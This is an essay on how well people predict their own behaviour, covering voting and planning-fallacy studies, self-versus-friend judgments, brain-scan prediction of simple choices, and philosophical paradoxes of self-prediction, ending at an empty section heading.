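Whether self-knowledge improves discrimination depends on what the other person knows. A peer who knows nothing about a particular student can only give the same answer for everyone, so the student will easily do better. But a peer who knew a few facts about her, such as how interested she was in the election and how pleased she would be if her candidate won, could predict about as well as she could. Those facts came from the student, so she did know something useful about her own mind. But she could tell a peer those facts in a minute, and the rest of what she knew about herself added little or nothing to her forecast.

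Strong bias can also limit discrimination when people can only answer yes or no. If 90% of a class say they will vote and 61% do, the correlation between answers and votes can't exceed 0.42, even if everyone who says no stays home. The students whose predictions had a correlation of 0.51 must have answered on a finer scale or been a different sample from the one in the table.

People can sometimes predict their peers' choices with very little information. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) describe a 1993 experiment by Robert Frank and colleagues in which participants met briefly and then predicted one another's choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their predictions were better than chance, although everyone knew beforehand that they would play the game and so had a reason to seem trustworthy.

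Dunning also cites studies in which people who know someone well predict what will happen to that person better than the person does. Supervisors and peers predicted surgical residents' final exam results better than the residents did, and peers were better at predicting who would get early promotion in the Navy. These are weaker tests of whether people know what they will do. Other people decide who gets promoted, so a colleague's opinion may predict promotion partly because superiors share it.

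### Finishing on time

People also mispredict when they will finish their own work. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy. Someone who commits it is confident that her project will go to plan, even though she knows that most similar projects have run late.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were near the end of their honours theses. They asked the students for their best estimate of when they would submit, and for the dates they would submit if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The students took 55.5 days on average to submit.

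| Forecast | Average days predicted | Share who finished by then | Correlation with actual days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% | 0.77 |
| If everything went well | 27.4 | 10.8% | 0.73 |
| If everything went poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% | 0.72 |

More than half the students missed even their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters after the call, so the true average delay was longer. The forecasts were still quite informative, because students who expected to take longer generally did. The errors were lopsided. Some students finished within five or ten days of their best estimate and a few finished extremely late, but hardly anyone finished well ahead of it.

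To check that the result wasn't peculiar to theses, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to name an academic task and a personal one they meant to finish in the coming week, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For academic tasks, students predicted 5.8 days on average and reported taking 10.7. For personal tasks, they predicted 5.0 days and took 9.2. The correlations between predicted and actual times were lower than for the theses, at 0.36 and 0.48. Students who were told that the researchers would check the accuracy of their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to make a good impression probably doesn't explain the bias.

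These students also said how certain they were of finishing on time. They were 74% certain on average about academic tasks and finished 37% of them by the predicted time. For personal tasks they were 70% certain and finished 42.5%. More confident students were a little more likely to be on time, with correlations of 0.29 and 0.23. In a further study of 78 students with a school project to finish, average certainty was 83.5% but only 43.6% finished on time, and certainty was not significantly related to whether they did.

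The predictions in that further study had the highest correlation with actual finishing times of any in these three experiments, at 0.81. It looks like excellent self-knowledge until one considers the deadlines. Finishing times correlated 0.91 with the deadlines, so a roommate who knew nothing except when each project was due could have ranked the students better than they ranked themselves. The students' predictions correlated 0.87 with the deadlines too. From these three numbers one can estimate how well the predictions would separate early finishers from late ones if every project had the same deadline:

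(0.81 − 0.87 × 0.91) / √((1 − 0.87²)(1 − 0.91²)) ≈ 0.09

This figure is rough, because the published correlations are rounded and may cover slightly different sets of students. But it suggests that nearly all of the apparent insight came from external deadlines. The thesis students had no such deadline, so their correlation of 0.77 must have some other source. They may simply have known how much they had left to write, which a supervisor who had seen the draft would also know.

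Outsiders do not always predict finishing times better than the people doing the task. In the paper's last experiment, observers overestimated how long other people would take, which is the opposite of the error people make about their own times.

### How long student romances last

People can have the information they need for a good forecast and still make a bad one. *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships* (MacDonald and Ross, 1999) reports an example. Students rated the quality of their relationship and predicted how long it would last, and their roommates and parents answered the same questions.

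The students were more optimistic and more confident than the parents and roommates, but their predictions tended to be less accurate. According to a 1997 Newswise announcement of the research, the roommates' predictions were the most accurate, followed by the parents'. But when the researchers used the quality ratings to predict which couples would still be together after a year, the students' ratings worked better than anyone else's.

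This finding supports Epley and Dunning's 2006 claim better than the voting correlations do. A student who rated her relationship as mediocre gave a better warning than her roommate could, but she still predicted that the relationship would last. MacDonald and Ross report that students concentrated on the strengths of their relationships, which would help to explain why their predictions lost the advantage that their ratings had.

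Some of the remaining error arises because romances are hard to predict. Gordon, Thorson and colleagues point out in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting* that researchers have spent decades identifying what makes relationships last on average but still find it hard to make accurate predictions about specific couples.

### What friends know better

In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), the psychologist Simine Vazire explains her model of which parts of their personality people know best and which their friends know better. Personality here means how someone typically thinks, feels and behaves. The model predicts that people know their internal traits, such as anxiety, better than their friends do, while friends are better judges of outward behaviour, such as talkativeness. It also predicts that friends are better judges of very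 desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge these well in themselves.

Vazire compared self-ratings and friends' ratings with behaviour in laboratory tasks. To measure anxiety, for example, participants gave a speech to a stern-looking experimenter about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, and coders counted nervous movements of the hands and mouth. People rated their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, and friends were more accurate about intelligence and creativity. The two were equally accurate about assertiveness and talkativeness. Vazire describes these results as consistent with her model, but it had predicted that friends would be more accurate about outward behaviour such as assertiveness and talkativeness.

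The friends also rated the participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. They exaggerated most about the people who scored highest, whereas the people who rated themselves highest were not the highest scorers. On intelligence and creativity, the friends were therefore more biased but better at distinguishing high scorers from low scorers. With voting, people were more biased when predicting their own behavior, so neither judging oneself nor judging someone else consistently leads to a particular kind of error.

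Laboratory tasks may not reflect what people do on an ordinary day. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) recorded 79 students for four days with a small device that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes. The students couldn't tell when it was running. Research assistants used about 300 usable recordings per student to code how often each student was watching television, talking on the phone, sitting in class and so on. Before the recording began, the students had rated how much they did each of 20 such things compared with the average person. Friends, parents and partners rated them in the same way. The table gives the correlations between these ratings and the recordings for some of the behaviours.

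| Behaviour | Student's own rating | Friends' and family's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Listening to music | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Talking on the phone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Arguing | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Attending class | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Talking one-on-one | −0.06 | 0.25 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

On average, people's predictions about themselves were exactly as accurate as those of informants who knew them. Pooling several informants' opinions doesn't explain this result, since a single friend's predictions still scored 0.23. Members of the public expected people to be better at predicting themselves. Vazire and Mehl asked 61 people in Austin, Texas, how well people can predict such behaviours in themselves and in others they know well, and the respondents gave the self a clear advantage for every behaviour except laughing.

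The difference in accuracy between students and informants was statistically significant for only three of the 20 behaviours. Students did better on arguing, while informants did better on attending class and talking one-on-one. The result for arguing is shaky because arguments occurred in only 0.2% of recordings, less than one recording per student. More surprisingly, students had almost no idea whether they attended class more than other people. Students and informants knew partly different things, since adding either set of ratings to the other improved the prediction slightly, explaining about another 4% of the variation between students.

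The correlation of 0.26 may understate how well students know their own behaviour, because four days is a short sample and even a perfect account of how a student usually behaves wouldn't match it exactly. A student might also know how often she sings but be wrong about how often other people do. The ratings concern typical behaviour, so they can't show how well she would predict a particular act on a particular day.

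The recordings also help explain why earlier research had produced conflicting results. In laboratory studies, other people had usually been at least as accurate as the person herself. But when Sidney Shrauger and colleagues asked people to predict events in their lives over six months, people did better than those close to them. Shrauger checked the predictions against what the participants later reported, which favours self-prediction. Someone who wrongly believes that she rarely forgets appointments may predict that she won't forget one, then forget it and later not remember forgetting it. *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* (Beer and Vazire, 2017) later tested Vazire's model with recordings of 87 people over two days and found modest effects.

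### Where self-prediction works well

The recordings showed that students were most accurate about television, music and the phone, which are habits for many people. Habits may be easier to predict because a person who expects to do what she usually does will usually be right. But students were poor at judging how much time they spent outdoors, which is just as much a part of daily life, and Vazire and Mehl thought it was too early to explain why some behaviours are more predictable than others.

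Voting is partly a habit too. Thomas Fujiwara, Kyle Meng and Tom Vogl used rain on past election days to estimate how strongly turnout at one US presidential election affects turnout at the next. They found that a one-percentage-point fall in past turnout lowers current turnout by 0.7 to 0.9 points, according to their abstract, which is reproduced in *On the ballot* (Lewis, 2014). Someone who always votes can therefore predict with some confidence that she will vote again, but so can a roommate who knows her record.

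Long experience with clear feedback doesn't always remove the bias. *Unskilled and optimistic* describes competitive bridge players who predicted their result before each session and learned the actual result afterwards. They knew how good they were relative to others and remembered their past results without bias, but they kept predicting that they would do better than they did. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* covers two studies by Patrick Heck and colleagues (2024) of tournament chess players, who remained overconfident after years of precise, public feedback on their strength. How well someone will play also depends on the opponents, so games test people's knowledge of their ability more than their knowledge of what they will choose to do.

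Strong intentions should also make for good predictions, provided that they last until it is time to act and nothing gets in the way. In the weekly tasks that Buehler and colleagues studied, every participant had named something they intended to do. By the end of the semester, students had finished 91 of the 97 academic tasks and 62 of the 78 personal ones. So a student who said "I'm going to write this essay" was very likely to be right, even though she was probably wrong about when. Timing matters more for voting than for an essay, because a student can't vote after the election is over.

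## Does missing access to inner processes explain these errors?

Missing access to inner processes can't explain most of the bias in the voting study that Dunning describes. Students overpredicted their own turnout by 29 percentage points, while peers overpredicted it by 6. Neither group could observe the neural activity that would lead a student to vote or stay home, and the peers couldn't observe the student's thoughts either. If missing access were enough to cause overprediction, the peers should have been at least as far off as the students.

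Another, more general reason to doubt that ignorance causes bias is that missing information should pull forecasts towards the average. For example, a forecaster who knows only a class's overall turnout should give that figure for every student, and her forecasts will have no bias. Forecasts end up too high only if the forecaster replaces the missing information with something that raises them, such as a hope or a plan.

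Someone who still blames missing access could reply that the roommate uses the outside view because she knows she can't see into the student's mind. The student, on this account, can see part of her own mind and, under the introspection illusion, mistakes that part for the whole. This is plausible, but it attributes her error to trusting a partial view too much rather than to the missing access itself. She could correct her forecast without seeing more of her mind, by judging herself as she judges her roommate.

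### What missing access could still explain

Missing access is a better candidate for explaining scatter, the error left once the bias is removed. The honours students' forecasts correlated 0.77 with the time they took to submit their theses, so the forecasts account for about 59% of the variation (0.77 squared). Some of the other 41% may come from mental processes the students couldn't observe, such as a slowly growing dislike of the topic. Some presumably comes from illness, slow supervisors and broken computers, which introspection could not have revealed.

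The voting correlations don't help much in separating these possibilities. The students' own predictions accounted for about 26% of the variation in who voted, and their peers' predictions for about 23%, so each left roughly three quarters unexplained. To find out how much of the unexplained variation comes from hidden processes, researchers would need a predictor who can observe those processes. Brain scanners are the closest thing they have tried.

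Missing access can also explain why people fail to notice some influences on their choices, such as a preference for whatever lies on the right. But a shopper could learn about this influence by reading about it, without observing it in herself. And the students who predicted whether they would help with the spilled jigsaw pieces already knew that other people help less in a group. Missing access may explain why introspection didn't reveal the same effect in themselves, but it can't explain why they left it out of their predictions about themselves.

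### Too much weight on present intentions

In 2006 the psychologists Derek Koehler and Connie Poon proposed that people predict their own actions by starting from how strongly they now intend to act, then adjusting too little for whatever might get in the way. People can judge the strength of an intention more easily than their chance of carrying it out, so they use the first judgment in place of the second.

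Koehler and Poon tested this by asking people how likely they were to complete an online survey for a student's research project. They told some participants that their help was crucial and others only that it would be useful. The stronger appeal strengthened intentions and raised predictions, but it had little effect on how many people took part. A reminder just before the survey began had little effect on predictions but a substantial effect on participation.

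Their group later studied more ordinary plans. Researchers stopped shoppers leaving a hardware store with supplies for a home project and asked how likely they were to finish it within 30 days. The 130 shoppers they reached again had put their chances at 92% on average, and 75% reported having finished. Of the 87 who had said they were 100% certain, 74 had finished. In a telephone survey, other people named a household project or leisure activity, such as a weekend away, that they hoped to complete within three months but had not yet begun. They gave themselves a 67% chance, and 31% did it. People over 40 were no better calibrated than younger people.

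When the researchers asked some of these people to rate likely obstacles and competing demands before making a prediction, their predictions were no lower, which suggests that the errors didn't come from simply forgetting about obstacles. People didn't expect too little trouble overall either. On a ten-point scale, those in the telephone survey rated the expected effect of obstacles at 5.8 on average, and three months later they rated the actual effect at 6.0. They were much worse at predicting how much trouble they would each have, as the correlation between each person's two ratings was only about 0.23. Examining her mind in week one can't tell a person about some obstacles, such as a roof that will leak in week six.

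In the telephone survey, predictions rose much faster than actual completion rates as people's intentions grew stronger. The shoppers showed a similar but statistically uncertain pattern. Those with the strongest possible intention predicted 97% and achieved 79%, while the rest predicted 73% and achieved 63%. This second group still overpredicted by 10 points, so either their weaker intentions also misled them or something besides intention raised their forecasts.

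People's intentions are of some use in predicting their behaviour. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites a synthesis of 422 studies in which the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.53, so intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour. The link looked weaker in experiments, where a medium-to-large change in intentions changed behaviour by only 0.36 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average).

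Some reasons for this gap are mundane. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8% of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. People also miss brief opportunities, follow old habits or change their minds. Of the properties of an intention that researchers have measured, stability over time best predicts whether people will act on it, and the student can't observe that stability by introspecting on Thursday.

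According to Sheeran and Webb, the gap between intention and action comes mainly from people who intend to act and don't. This produces bias, because the errors would cancel out only if equally many people acted after intending not to. Rogers and Aida found that many people who said they would not vote did vote, so the size of the bias will depend on the behaviour.

An experiment on exam scores shows most directly that the problem is how people weigh information. Dunning and Erik Helzer asked students to predict their own score on a coming exam, and gave each student's past results and target score to a peer, who also predicted the score. The students relied more on their target score and the peers more on past results, which explained why the peers were less optimistic. The two sets of predictions correlated equally well with the actual scores. The same people considered past behaviour more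 informative when predicting someone else, but thought that a person predicting them would do better to know what they were aiming for.

A student who couldn't introspect at all would not make this mistake, because she would not know how determined she was. She would have to rely on her record, as her roommate does. So some of the bias comes from what people can observe in themselves, and observing less of it or trusting it less would make them less biased.

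### Ignoring the situation

*Why we're better at predicting other people's behaviour than our own* (Jarrett, 2012) describes two more experiments that Balcetis and Dunning ran alongside the one with the jigsaw pieces. In one, students could give part of their participation fee to charity after watching a funny or a boring video. Those put in a bad mood by the boring video gave 23% less. In the other, students marked their own quiz and cheated more when anonymous. Students who only predicted what would happen expected both effects in their peers but underestimated how large they would be. They expected that they themselves would be just as generous in a bad mood and no more likely to cheat when anonymous.

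Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". He thinks people understand fairly well how circumstances constrain others but see themselves as free agents whose actions depend on their character and decisions. People considering the savings service, for example, thought the strength of their intentions would keep them within their budget. Dunning also reports that people asked to predict who will give to charity treat it as a question about character, but explain giving in terms of the situation once they face a request for money themselves. People seem to see a situation's influence more easily when they are in it, which is too late to help them predict what they will do.

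The hardware-store results seem to conflict with this, because those shoppers did allow for obstacles. But people may find it easier to predict that something will block their plans than that they will stop wanting to carry them out. Running out of paint stops someone from doing what she still wants to do, while a bad mood or the presence of other bystanders changes what she wants, or at least what she feels she ought to do. The shoppers could also rate only the obstacles that had occurred to them, and nobody knows how many others they left out.

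### Self-flattery

A simpler explanation for the results on helping, giving and cheating is that students want to think well of themselves. All three are moral behaviours, so a student with this motive will say that she would help, give and be honest in any situation. She would then seem to neglect the situation even if she understood its influence perfectly. Balcetis and Dunning recognised this difficulty, and wrote that people either fail to realise that their knowledge applies to themselves or choose not to.

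Self-flattery can't easily explain all of these errors. People overpredicted their weekends away and their bicycle repairs, which say little about their moral character. The hardware-store study concluded that its results could be explained without assuming a self-flattering motive. Still, people might be flattering themselves if they like to think they get things done. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to study a behaviour that is strongly affected by the situation but that nobody plans or takes pride in, such as choosing the right-most pair of stockings. If people still expected the situation to affect others but not themselves, self-flattery would be an unlikely cause.

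Optimism may also have practical benefits. Sheeran and Webb cite research in which people who set optimistic goals put in more effort than people who set realistic ones, and performed better as a result. An athlete who predicts 20 training sessions and completes 14 forecasts less accurately than one who predicts and completes 10, but she trains more. If optimism regularly helps like this, people have less reason to correct it.

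### Imagining a different state

The economist George Loewenstein's term "empathy gap" refers to the difficulty of imagining how one will act in a different bodily or emotional state. Someone who has just eaten can easily promise to skip dessert tomorrow. Sheeran and Webb describe research on the "cold-to-hot" version of this gap, in which people who set goals while calm or full are less likely to achieve them because they haven't allowed for arousal or hunger. They may revise the goal when the time comes. *Restraint Bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of smokers trying to quit. Those who think they can resist temptation are more likely to expose themselves to it, and so more likely to relapse.

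Of the rival explanations, this one comes closest to missing access, because a person can't observe a state she isn't in. But when someone who is full predicts whether she will want dessert tomorrow, the hunger that will change her mind doesn't exist yet, so even perfect insight into her present state wouldn't reveal it. Imagining the dessert doesn't help either, because she judges its appeal while she is full.

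Better imagination might not be enough to correct these errors. In the charity experiment, the students making predictions weren't in the bad mood that the boring video produced, but they still expected that mood to make their peers less generous. They just didn't apply this expectation to themselves. However, the experiment involved only mild boredom, and people may have much more trouble predicting the effects of strong pain or craving, both on others and on themselves.

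### Do people think they are less predictable than others?

If people exempt themselves from what they know about others, they might also believe that their own actions are harder to predict than other people's. Pronin and Kugler (2010) tested whether people believe this in *People believe they have more free will than others*. In their first experiment, students rated how predictable past and future events were, either in their own lives or in a roommate's, and they rated their own lives as less predictable. Participants also thought that more paths, both good and bad, were open in their own futures than in their peers'. The inclusion of bad paths suggests that they weren't only flattering themselves.

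*Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment three times. Participants rated the predictability of three past events (their choice of university, their choice of subject and a failure in dating) and three future ones (their career, whom they would marry and where they would live). The table gives effect sizes, calculated as the difference between the average ratings divided by the standard deviation. A negative number means that people rated themselves as less predictable than someone close to them.

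| Sample | Past events | Future events |
|---|---|---|
| Pronin and Kugler's original | −0.72 | −0.82 |
| 47 students in Hong Kong | −0.40 | −0.79 |
| 126 US students online | −0.23 | −0.29 |
| 424 US students online, each rating one event period for one person | −0.21 | −0.46 |
| 434 US students online, each rating both people | 0.05 | −0.04 |

For past events, none of the replications found a statistically significant difference. For future events, the difference was significant in Hong Kong and in the sample of 424, but not in the sample of 126. Excluding people who rated both themselves and someone else, Chandrashekar and colleagues estimated the effect for past and future events together at −0.36 (95% interval −0.52 to −0.20), compared with −1.08 in the original study. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen self-rating will be lower than a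 randomly chosen rating of someone else about 60% of the time, compared with about 78% for the original effect. The belief seems to be real but much weaker than the first experiment suggested.

The effect vanished when the same people rated both themselves and someone else. Chandrashekar and colleagues take this as a sign that people overlook something and correct it once they can compare, since a wish to feel special should produce the effect even when they can compare. Participants may also have noticed the two sets of questions and tried to look consistent, and the researchers accept that they don't know which explanation is right. They also doubt whether the ratings measure belief in free will, because a participant who calls her own life unpredictable may only mean that other people are bad at predicting it.

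These ratings can be consistent with the confident forecasts people make about themselves. A student can be 90% sure she will vote and still consider her life less predictable than her roommate's if she thinks her future depends on her own decisions. She would then expect to know what she will do as soon as she has decided, but wouldn't expect an outsider to know it from her record. Dunning summarises Pronin and Kugler's findings in much this way, saying that people believe their own intentions and desires have more power over the future than other people's do. Someone who believes this has an apparent reason to ignore her record when predicting what she will do.

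### What would a view of the brain add?

If missing access to substrate-level processes limits self-prediction, an observer with that access should predict better. Neuroscientists have tested this in a limited way by recording people's brain activity before very simple choices.

*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes the best-known experiment, by Benjamin Libet. Participants watched a clock, flexed a wrist whenever they chose, and noted when they first felt the urge to do so. They reported the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement. But the readiness potential, an electrical signal that builds up slowly over the parts of the brain that control movement, had begun about 550 milliseconds before the movement. This seems to show that the brain starts preparing a movement about a third of a second before the person knows about it.

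To see the readiness potential clearly, researchers usually average many recordings, lining them up backwards from the moment of movement. This selects only brain activity that ended in a movement. To predict movements from the signal, researchers would also need to know how often a similar build-up isn't followed by a movement.

In 2008 Chun Siong Soon and colleagues tried to predict from brain scans which of two actions a person would choose. As *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains, participants pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they liked. The researchers trained a program called a pattern classifier to recognize the brain activity that came before each choice, then tested it on new recordings. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives its accuracy as 55–60%, up to seven seconds before participants reported being aware of their decision. Guessing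 would be right 50% of the time. In *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, Bode, He and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and reached up to 57%, with the earliest signal about 7.5 seconds ahead.

An outsider without a scanner can predict these choices slightly better than the scanner can, because people who try to choose freely are not quite random. *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices* (Soon, Allefeld and colleagues, 2014) reports that a program could predict 62–64% of choices from the person's previous choice and any slight preference for one side. The scanner gets at most 60% right, and a coin flip about 50%. A person who kept track of the last press and knew how to use it would get a little over 60%.

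Critics suggested that the scanner had only detected traces of the previous choice. Soon and colleagues replied that, if so, the same brain activity should reveal the previous choice even better than the next one. When they tried to decode the previous choice from that activity, they found no information about it. The activity therefore seems to carry some information about the next choice that doesn't come from the previous one, but not much. A forecast that is right 60% of the time supplies about 0.03 of the one bit needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

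These low figures don't show how well someone could predict with full access to a brain, because a scanner records only blurred, delayed traces of the activity of many neurons. The task is also unusual, because participants had no reason to prefer either button. A student deciding whether to vote has reasons, and knowing them may help a forecaster far more than a scan would.

### Has the brain already decided?

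Whether people are missing anything when they fail to notice the build-up depends on what the build-up is. The neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues argue that it may come from random fluctuations, and that the decision happens much later. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, set out the model. A quantity x starts at zero and changes at every small time step Δt, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold:

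change in x = I·Δt − k·x·Δt + noise

Here I is a constant push, which represents the demand to move sooner or later, and k is the rate at which x leaks away. Suppose I is 1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 2.5. Without noise, x would rise towards 2, where the push and the leak cancel, and the person would never move. Noise makes x fluctuate, and eventually a series of upward fluctuations carries it over the threshold. If a researcher lines up many such trials at the moment of crossing and averages the values of x leading up to it, the result is a smooth rise that resembles the readiness potential.

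On this reading, the brain hasn't yet made a decision during the early part of the rise. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* notes that the model puts the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of it. Introspection would therefore have no decision to detect half a second before the movement.

Bogler and colleagues doubt that randomness matters so much. They point out that the evidence for it is indirect, and that a model with no randomness during the build-up can explain the data about as well. They also simulated Schurger's model with its published settings and found that the constant push contributed more than the noise. In 52.7% of runs, x crossed the threshold within the first five seconds, while the push was still driving it up. Without the push, the model still produced a realistic readiness potential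 but no longer matched how long people wait before moving. The shape of the signal is therefore poor evidence of how much of the process is random.

Other experiments suggest that a more consistent process of preparation precedes voluntary movement. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) let participants skip a long wait for a target whenever they chose, and compared these voluntary skips with instructed ones. Electrical activity in the brain became less variable from trial to trial before voluntary skips.

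This disagreement affects how much access to the brain could improve a prediction. If a regular process leads up to the movement, an observer with better instruments could follow it and predict the movement's timing more accurately. If noise triggers the movement, even a perfect record of the brain would give only a short warning. That warning might still be useful, because brain noise is correlated over time. A high value is likely to be followed by another high one, as Schurger (2018) points out in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*.

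In either case the warning comes only seconds ahead, whereas the student in the interview has to predict several days ahead. *There Is No Free Won't* reports that when people could choose to act at once or wait, their choice depended on how prepared their motor system was just before the signal to decide. Someone asked on Thursday to predict a choice they will make the following Tuesday could not consult that state, even with a scanner, because it does not exist yet.

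## Would full knowledge of its own workings let a system predict itself?

Suppose the scanner has no limits, and on Thursday it gives the student a complete and correct description of her brain. She also knows the physical laws that govern it and owns a computer that can finish any calculation instantly. Suppose too that those laws are deterministic, so the present state of the world fixes everything that will happen. It seems that she could now find out whether she will vote on Tuesday.

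A student with a full description of her own workings still couldn't be sure whether she will vote on Tuesday, because that also depends on what happens to her before then, such as a phone call or a bout of flu. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, argues that no system inside a universe can gather all the information it would need. However many past events the system knows about, the laws of physics allow something else to arrive in time to change the outcome. According to relativity, what happens here one second from now can depend on events happening now up to 300,000 kilometres away, and no signal from those events can have arrived yet. Few distant events affect whether a student votes, so very good predictions are still possible. But some predictions would fail even if she knew everything relevant to the choice.

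### Predictions that defeat themselves

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, describe a system that must predict whether an agent will choose 0 or 1, for instance how a person will vote in a referendum. The system prints its prediction, P, at a set time before the agent takes its action, A. The prediction succeeds if

P = A

Now suppose that the agent reads the prediction before acting. Suppose also that it is contrapredictive, meaning that it does something other than what it has learned was predicted of it. With only two options, it does the opposite:

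A = not-P

The agent chooses 1 if the system prints 0, and 0 if it prints 1. A correct prediction P would therefore have to satisfy P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 does.

An agent doesn't need to be human or behave randomly to defy a prediction it is given. Ismael's example is a box with a red and a green light, built to flash red when someone feeds it the prediction "green", and green when someone feeds it "red". *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2023) gives a computer program of about ten lines that asks the user whether it will choose true or false, then chooses the other. Anyone who reads the program can see exactly how it works.

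More knowledge doesn't help the predictor either. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The agent will then choose 1, and anyone who knows this rule, including the predictor, can work that out in advance. But the predictor can't print 1, because the agent would then choose 0. Rummens writes in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (2022) that a predictor can have the correct answer in memory and be unable to reveal it without making it false.

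Some philosophers thought that a fast enough predictor could succeed by revising its prediction until the agent had no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers rule this out by requiring the final prediction to be made early enough for the agent to respond. A prediction made at the last possible instant may well be right, but it gives almost no advance knowledge of what the agent will do.

A system that predicts itself usually learns the prediction automatically. But few people try to falsify their own forecasts. A student who works out that she will vote, for example, is unlikely to stay home on election day just to prove herself wrong. The paradox shows that some agents would falsify any prediction they learned of, but it gives no reason to think that people or machines are usually like this.

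### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a predicting machine can't fully predict its own future. Rummens and Cuypers find three arguments in his paper. In two of them, Popper suggested that a physical predictor can't describe its own act of describing, and can't hold enough information about itself. In the third, he used Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some mathematical questions undecidable. He suggested that a machine could not foresee whether it would later be able to answer such a question about itself. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the machine to respond to mathematical questions with an error message, and that this response would be easy to predict.

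In 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a prediction of a person's choice counts as true only if it would hold whether or not she learned of it and believed it. Since believing a prediction could change what she does, he thought her choice stays "logically indeterminate" until she makes it. This is a very demanding standard of truth. If the roommate seals a note saying "she will vote" in an envelope and the student votes, most people would say the note was true, even if reading it would have kept her at home.

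Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, introduced the contrapredictive agent, which acts contrary to any prediction of its behavior. In Scriven's version, nobody has to tell the agent the prediction. It has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to work out the prediction itself, so hiding the prediction is useless. Scriven concluded that the available information must imply either a wrong prediction or none.

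Scriven used a simple experiment to argue that a person can do the opposite of a prediction based on complete knowledge of them. One person guesses aloud whether a second person will turn his head left or right, and the second person turns it the other way. An all-knowing predictor would also have had to say left or right, so each guess has an even chance of matching its prediction. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched is 1 in 1,024. The second person has falsified every guess, so he has almost certainly falsified at least one that matched.

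According to Rummens and Cuypers, Scriven confused what the information implies with what a predictor inside the world can produce. They write the starting state of the universe as U₀. Because the universe is deterministic, U₀ fixes both the prediction and the action:

P = g(U₀)

A = h(U₀)

The prediction is correct only if P = A, but P and A already have their values, so this third equation may or may not hold. An imaginary observer outside the universe doesn't have this problem, because her prediction, P*, is not an event in the universe and can take whatever value A has. If the predictor prints 0 by default, she foresees that it will print 0 and that the agent will choose 1, so she sets P* to 1.

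A real bystander can do nearly as well, as long as the agent never learns what she predicts. When there are only two options, a bystander who hears the prediction knows that the agent will take the other one. But if the agent is choosing among ten dishes, she knows only which dish it will avoid. Scriven points out that a contrapredictive agent can also defeat several predictors at once if it has enough options. It needs one more option than there are predictors, because the predictors may each name a different one.

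### Does the paradox count against determinism?

Syrakos argues that the paradox shows nothing about determinism, because the predictor fails only when its instructions are impossible to follow. Some philosophers have hoped it would show that a deterministic world leaves room for freedom. In one of Syrakos's examples, you look at an empty square on a sheet of paper and have to indicate whether it will be filled or empty in a few seconds. You must indicate "empty" by filling it in with a pencil and "filled" by leaving it alone. You will certainly fail, but that does not show that the square is hard to predict.

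Syrakos is right about determinism. The predictor fails because the agent's reaction is fixed, so the example depends on that reaction not being free. Rummens and Cuypers agree that everything in their example remains determined. They also deny that freedom requires unpredictability. They describe a man who learns of a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed the next day. If he sees no good reason not to help, he is no less free for doing what was predicted.

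Still, the paradox limits what someone can truthfully tell an agent. A roommate who has to tell her forecast to a student determined to defy it is in the same position as the person with the pencil, however much she knows about the student. Someone predicting the position of Jupiter can ignore the effect of her calculations on its orbit, but a system predicting itself can't assume that its calculations leave its behaviour unchanged, because they are part of what it does.

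Syrakos also argues that no computer could predict its own future completely, even if nothing in it were contrapredictive. Suppose a computer calculates its own behaviour twice as fast as it happens, so that after five seconds it has worked out its state at ten seconds. Its state at ten seconds must include its prediction for 20 seconds, which must include its prediction for 40, and so on for ever. A finite memory can't store endless predictions. A computer that is also doing another job has even less room, since only part of its memory is free to represent the whole.

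This argument applies only to predictions of every bit in the computer's memory. Predicting an action doesn't require that much detail. Like the alarm clock's display, a self-model can be small enough to fit inside the system and still include the fact that someone wants to know.

### When an announced prediction can be right

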